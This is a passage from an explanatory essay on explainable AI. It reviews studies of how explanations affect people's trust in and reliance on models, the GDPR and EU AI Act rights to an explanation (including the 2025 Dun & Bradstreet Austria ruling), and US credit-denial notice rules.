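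Confidence scores show a similar mismatch. The IBM designers repeatedly dismissed them as hard for users to act on, and one called a score of 67 per cent "a stupid and hard to use metric". Yet people who saw the model's answer and confidence did as well as those who also had explanations. Liao and Varshney report that, in other studies, information about uncertainty helped people decide when to rely on a model more than explanations of single predictions did. People's requests are good evidence of what they want to know, but a much poorer guide to what will help them decide.

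### Trust without understanding

Technical training doesn't fully protect people from trusting explanations too much. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools and surveyed 197 data scientists. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a type of model that people can read directly. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots meant. Liao and Varshney add that merely having explanations could make data scientists overconfident that a model was ready for use. This is worrying because data scientists are supposed to find a model's faults before those faults affect other people.

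An explanation may increase ordinary users' trust even if it has no content. Liao and Varshney describe an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which a food recommendation program gained about as much trust from explanations with no useful information as from real ones. Langer found something similar about empty reasons in 1978. An increase in trust is therefore not enough to show that an explanation has told people anything.

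People affected by a decision may care more about whether it was fair than about whether they could have predicted it. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) ran three studies of how people judged the justice of automated decisions, using cases such as loans and insurance. They compared four styles of explanation: how much each input counted, what change would have altered the decision, a similar past case, and statistics about people in the same categories. The style affected participants' judgments mainly when they could compare several styles. When each person saw only one, differences between the cases mattered more than differences between the explanations.

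A refused applicant normally receives one letter in one style, so changing the style might do little for her sense of justice. Even if a different style made the decision seem more just to her, the lender would not have treated her any better. Participants also objected to reducing a person to a statistic at all, and a better explanation of the statistic can't really answer that complaint.

Explanations seem to help more when researchers match them to a specific question. In a study that Liao and Varshney describe, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues asked participants to judge the fairness of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and compared four explanations of it. One explanation described what would have had to be different about a defendant for the model to predict a low risk. It was better than two general descriptions of the model at revealing that the model treated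 similar people of different races differently. The general descriptions had some use, but they didn't direct participants' attention to the comparison between similar people of different races.

Explanations should also suit the amount of effort people can make. Liao and Varshney report that AI novices in one study gained less from explanations than experts did, and were more likely to feel satisfied when they shouldn't have been. People with little time also process explanations less well. One remedy is to have people decide before they see the model's recommendation, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did in their third experiment. This slows people down, which may be acceptable for a cancer diagnosis but is a problem in an emergency department.

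### Explanations in conversation

Meta-analyses suggest that the early disappointments were not unusual. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people did better with an AI's advice and explanations than with no help, but no better than with the advice alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. An average over so many tasks can hide particular explanations that work well, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that explaining a model generally improves decisions.

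Most of those explanations were fixed displays that people could not question. Language models may change this, because a user can now ask why an applicant's late payments mattered, object to the answer and ask about her savings instead. Such an exchange is much closer to what Miller described and to what the professionals in Hoffman and colleagues' work did when they went to find a developer.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju, 2025) compared two ways of explaining a model to people who were using its help to decide on loan applications. Some explored the explanations on a dashboard, and others got them through a conversation. Those who had the conversation understood the model better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the model too much, and this overreliance was greater when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers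 suspect that both the dashboard and the conversation made people overestimate how well they understood the system.

Language models also explain their own answers, and here too people struggle to tell good answers from bad. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people more likely to rely on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

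Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both gave people something they could check without knowing how the model worked. A lender could similarly attach the applicant's recorded income and payment history to its explanation, so that she could compare them with her own records.

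## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

The law in many countries makes lenders explain at least some decisions, so legislators and judges have had to say what an explanation must contain. They attach the duty to decisions rather than to models. A bank that refuses a loan because of a score may have to explain the refusal, but a student who makes a prediction from the Titanic's passenger list doesn't have to explain it. The rules in the European Union and the United States mostly entitle the refused person to an input-output explanation or a short account of how the decision was made, and none of them requires a full mechanism explanation.

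### A disputed phrase in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people see the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Article 15 also covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to these decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

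The GDPR's articles on automated decisions don't contain the word "explanation". Recital 71, part of the preamble, says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of such a decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights on their own. In a 2017 article, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. Legislators had considered putting this right in the binding text but left it out. On this reading, a company could satisfy the law with a general description of its system, written before it made any decisions.

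Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. People can hardly contest a decision without knowing why it went against them. This seems the better reading of "meaningful", but the drafting history was real evidence for the other side, and the EU's highest court did not settle the question until 2025.

### The ten-euro phone contract

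The dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her anything more.

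Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing further. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough.

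CK then challenged the city before a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert wanted it to disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her for poor credit.

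The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much a company must disclose, whether the recipient must be able to verify it, and what happens if the information includes trade secrets or other people's data. The case was further complicated because the operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had turned CK away. The Court of Justice had already ruled on a similar arrangement in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* reports, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when dealing with the person. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the duty to disclose because its customer made the final choice.

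### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025 the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English version requires "meaningful" information, which can suggest that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word meaning useful, and the Romanian uses one meaning relevant. The Court treated these senses as complementary. For "logic", the Czech version has a word meaning procedure and the Polish has one meaning principles. The Court used both in its test, which requires a company to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

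The Court relied more on the purpose of the right than on the translations. It reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they can't understand the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument. The Court also cited recital 71, so the preamble did help to establish the right.

According to the Court, a company can't meet this standard merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even an accurate and complete mechanism explanation would therefore fail the legal test on its own. A company also can't use its system's complexity as an excuse. CK must at least be able to understand which of her personal data the company used.

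The Court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, which they thought the law did not require at the time. If CK learned that she would have got the contract with the same record but a different address, she could ask why the company was judging her by where she lived, which she could not have asked after reading about "equal weighting".

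The Court did not say which changes a company must report, how many, or how to decide which are most relevant, so a company could still pick the ones that suit it. The Court also said only that the Vienna court "could" accept this kind of answer. A lender that sent everyone a single counterfactual would be taking a risk if, for example, it left out most of the data that had affected the score.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a plausible description of some other calculation would not be enough. If the company had reached one result by weighting CK's data equally and a different one in the assessment it sent to the operator, it had to explain the difference. CK was also entitled to see the assessment.

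A person can check whether her data were correct under a separate part of Article 15, which gives her access to the data themselves. This separation is sensible because an explanation of her score might leave out a figure that a clerk entered wrongly.

### Who may see a trade secret

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion, because somebody has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see but should not withhold everything.

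This arrangement partly solves the problem that companies have an interest in giving explanations that flatter them. CK can't tell whether a letter matches the calculation, but an authority with the formula and other customers' scores could find out. The Court did not adopt the expert's list of minimum disclosures or hold that CK must be able to verify everything herself. She would have to trust the authority to check carefully, and most people who receive an unconvincing letter will never ask an authority to check it.

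### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that are fully automated in the Court's broad sense. If a loan officer considers a model's score along with an interview and the applicant's bank statements, the right may not apply. The EU's AI Act covers some of these cases.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the decision. It covers the systems listed in Annex III, such as those for judging creditworthiness and choosing job applicants, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the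 decision taken" (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

Like the GDPR, this rule serves the affected person, but it answers a different question. She learns what part the system played in the refusal and what else counted, which is closer to an outcome explanation. A bank might have to tell her that a score above the limit sends an application to a loan officer, and that the officer refused hers because her contract was about to end. A list of feature attributions would not satisfy the rule, because it would leave out the officer's decision. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may know very little about how the model works but should know how its staff use the score.

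Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this restriction and the article's limit to high-risk systems may reduce its practical effect. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling strengthens the argument, since the more decisions the GDPR covers, the fewer are left for Article 86. But people often make decisions with a model's help, so many should still be left for Article 86 to cover.

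### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act still applies from 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed much of the Act in July 2026. The official text of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and the main duties of the companies that build and use them. For systems listed in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not in the list of exceptions to the general date. The unofficial copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*, also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the right.

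The right's effect before December 2027 is much less clear. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, but the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators' reasons for the delay, such as late technical standards, have little to do with telling her why the bank refused her.

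The amended Article 111 is a greater obstacle for her. It exempts organisations using high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant part of the Act applies, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this covers every lending system in use in 2026. Private lenders could keep using them after 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, while systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the amendment's explanation of it is mostly about sparing manufacturers the burden of certifying their products again.

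A similar conflict affects companies' duty to register high-risk systems, which is set out in a separate article. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the amendment did not postpone this duty, although the database would not exist until the second half of 2027. Until somebody resolves these conflicts, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

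The delay does affect other audiences, because the postponed sections include the duties to make high-risk systems understandable to the organisations that use them and the people who oversee them. These duties are the parts of the Act most likely to require knowledge of how a model works.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In 1976, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to explain refusals, hoping to discourage discrimination and teach rejected applicants how to qualify. The requirement applies whether a person or a model makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must give the specific principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that it isn't enough to cite internal policies or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

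In its official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a denial but sets no fixed number. The reasons must be the real ones, so a bank that rejected an applicant because she was on a blacklist could not send her a list of the features that had lowered her score. If the bank did use a score, and the age of her car was a principal reason for the denial, it must tell her so even if she can't see what this has to do with repaying a loan.

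The notice answers the applicant's question "What counted most against me?", usually with something very like a feature attribution. As with other attributions, the answer depends on a comparison. The interpretation lets a lender choose the factors on which she scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose an invented lender requires 50 points and scores two factors:

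| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Time in job | 10 | 15 | 25 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points short on payment history and 5 on time in her job, so payment history comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on payment history and 15 on time in her job, so time in her job comes first. A lender could lawfully use either comparison. The first seems more useful to someone who wants to qualify, because it compares her with people who narrowly did.

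### Applying the US rule to complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific reasons, just as other lenders must, and cannot defend themselves by saying that their model is too opaque to understand. It also warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that a lender relying on one must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. This is close to Rudin's position, since a lender that could not check its explanations would have to use a more readable model.

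The regulator's sample form lists reasons that lenders can tick, such as "Credit application incomplete". In a second circular, in 2023, the regulator told lenders not to tick the closest reason if the real one was something else. For example, if a lender had cut someone's credit because of the kinds of shop she used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation* by the NCLC, a consumer law organisation, the CFPB did not question the circulars' content or conclusions in its withdrawal notice. The CFPB had adopted a general policy of avoiding new guidance. The withdrawal did not change the act or Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. Lenders therefore still had to give accurate and specific reasons, but with less official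 advice on how specific to be.

### Notices that tell people little

Critics can reasonably say that a notice may satisfy these rules and still be nearly useless. The US interpretation doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. America's Credit Unions notes that a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This did little harm when lenders used simple scorecards, because most people could guess which way a factor needed to change. With a neural network that guess may be wrong, so a notice that lists only "income" might not tell an applicant whether a raise would improve her chances.

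The notice also doesn't have to give the reasons for the lender's rule, which Vredenburgh thinks applicants need. The EU rules go somewhat further by linking the explanation to a right to contest the decision, but a company could probably satisfy them by describing its procedure accurately without defending it.

Even a short notice can help an applicant find a factual mistake, especially as federal law entitles her to a free copy of the credit report the lender used. The notice is much less useful to an applicant whose records are correct. A few words about the direction of each factor would help her considerably without revealing the lender's formula.

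CK's case is some evidence of how a right to an explanation works in practice, though people who go to court for years over a small phone contract are unusual. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a business manual from Austria's Sozialministerium, says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action, but CK had to take legal action to get the explanation. She won a final ruling in 2019, but the office responsible for enforcing it accepted a description that seemed to contradict the result. More than five years later, the Court of Justice told the Vienna court, which still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet should send her, what to look for.
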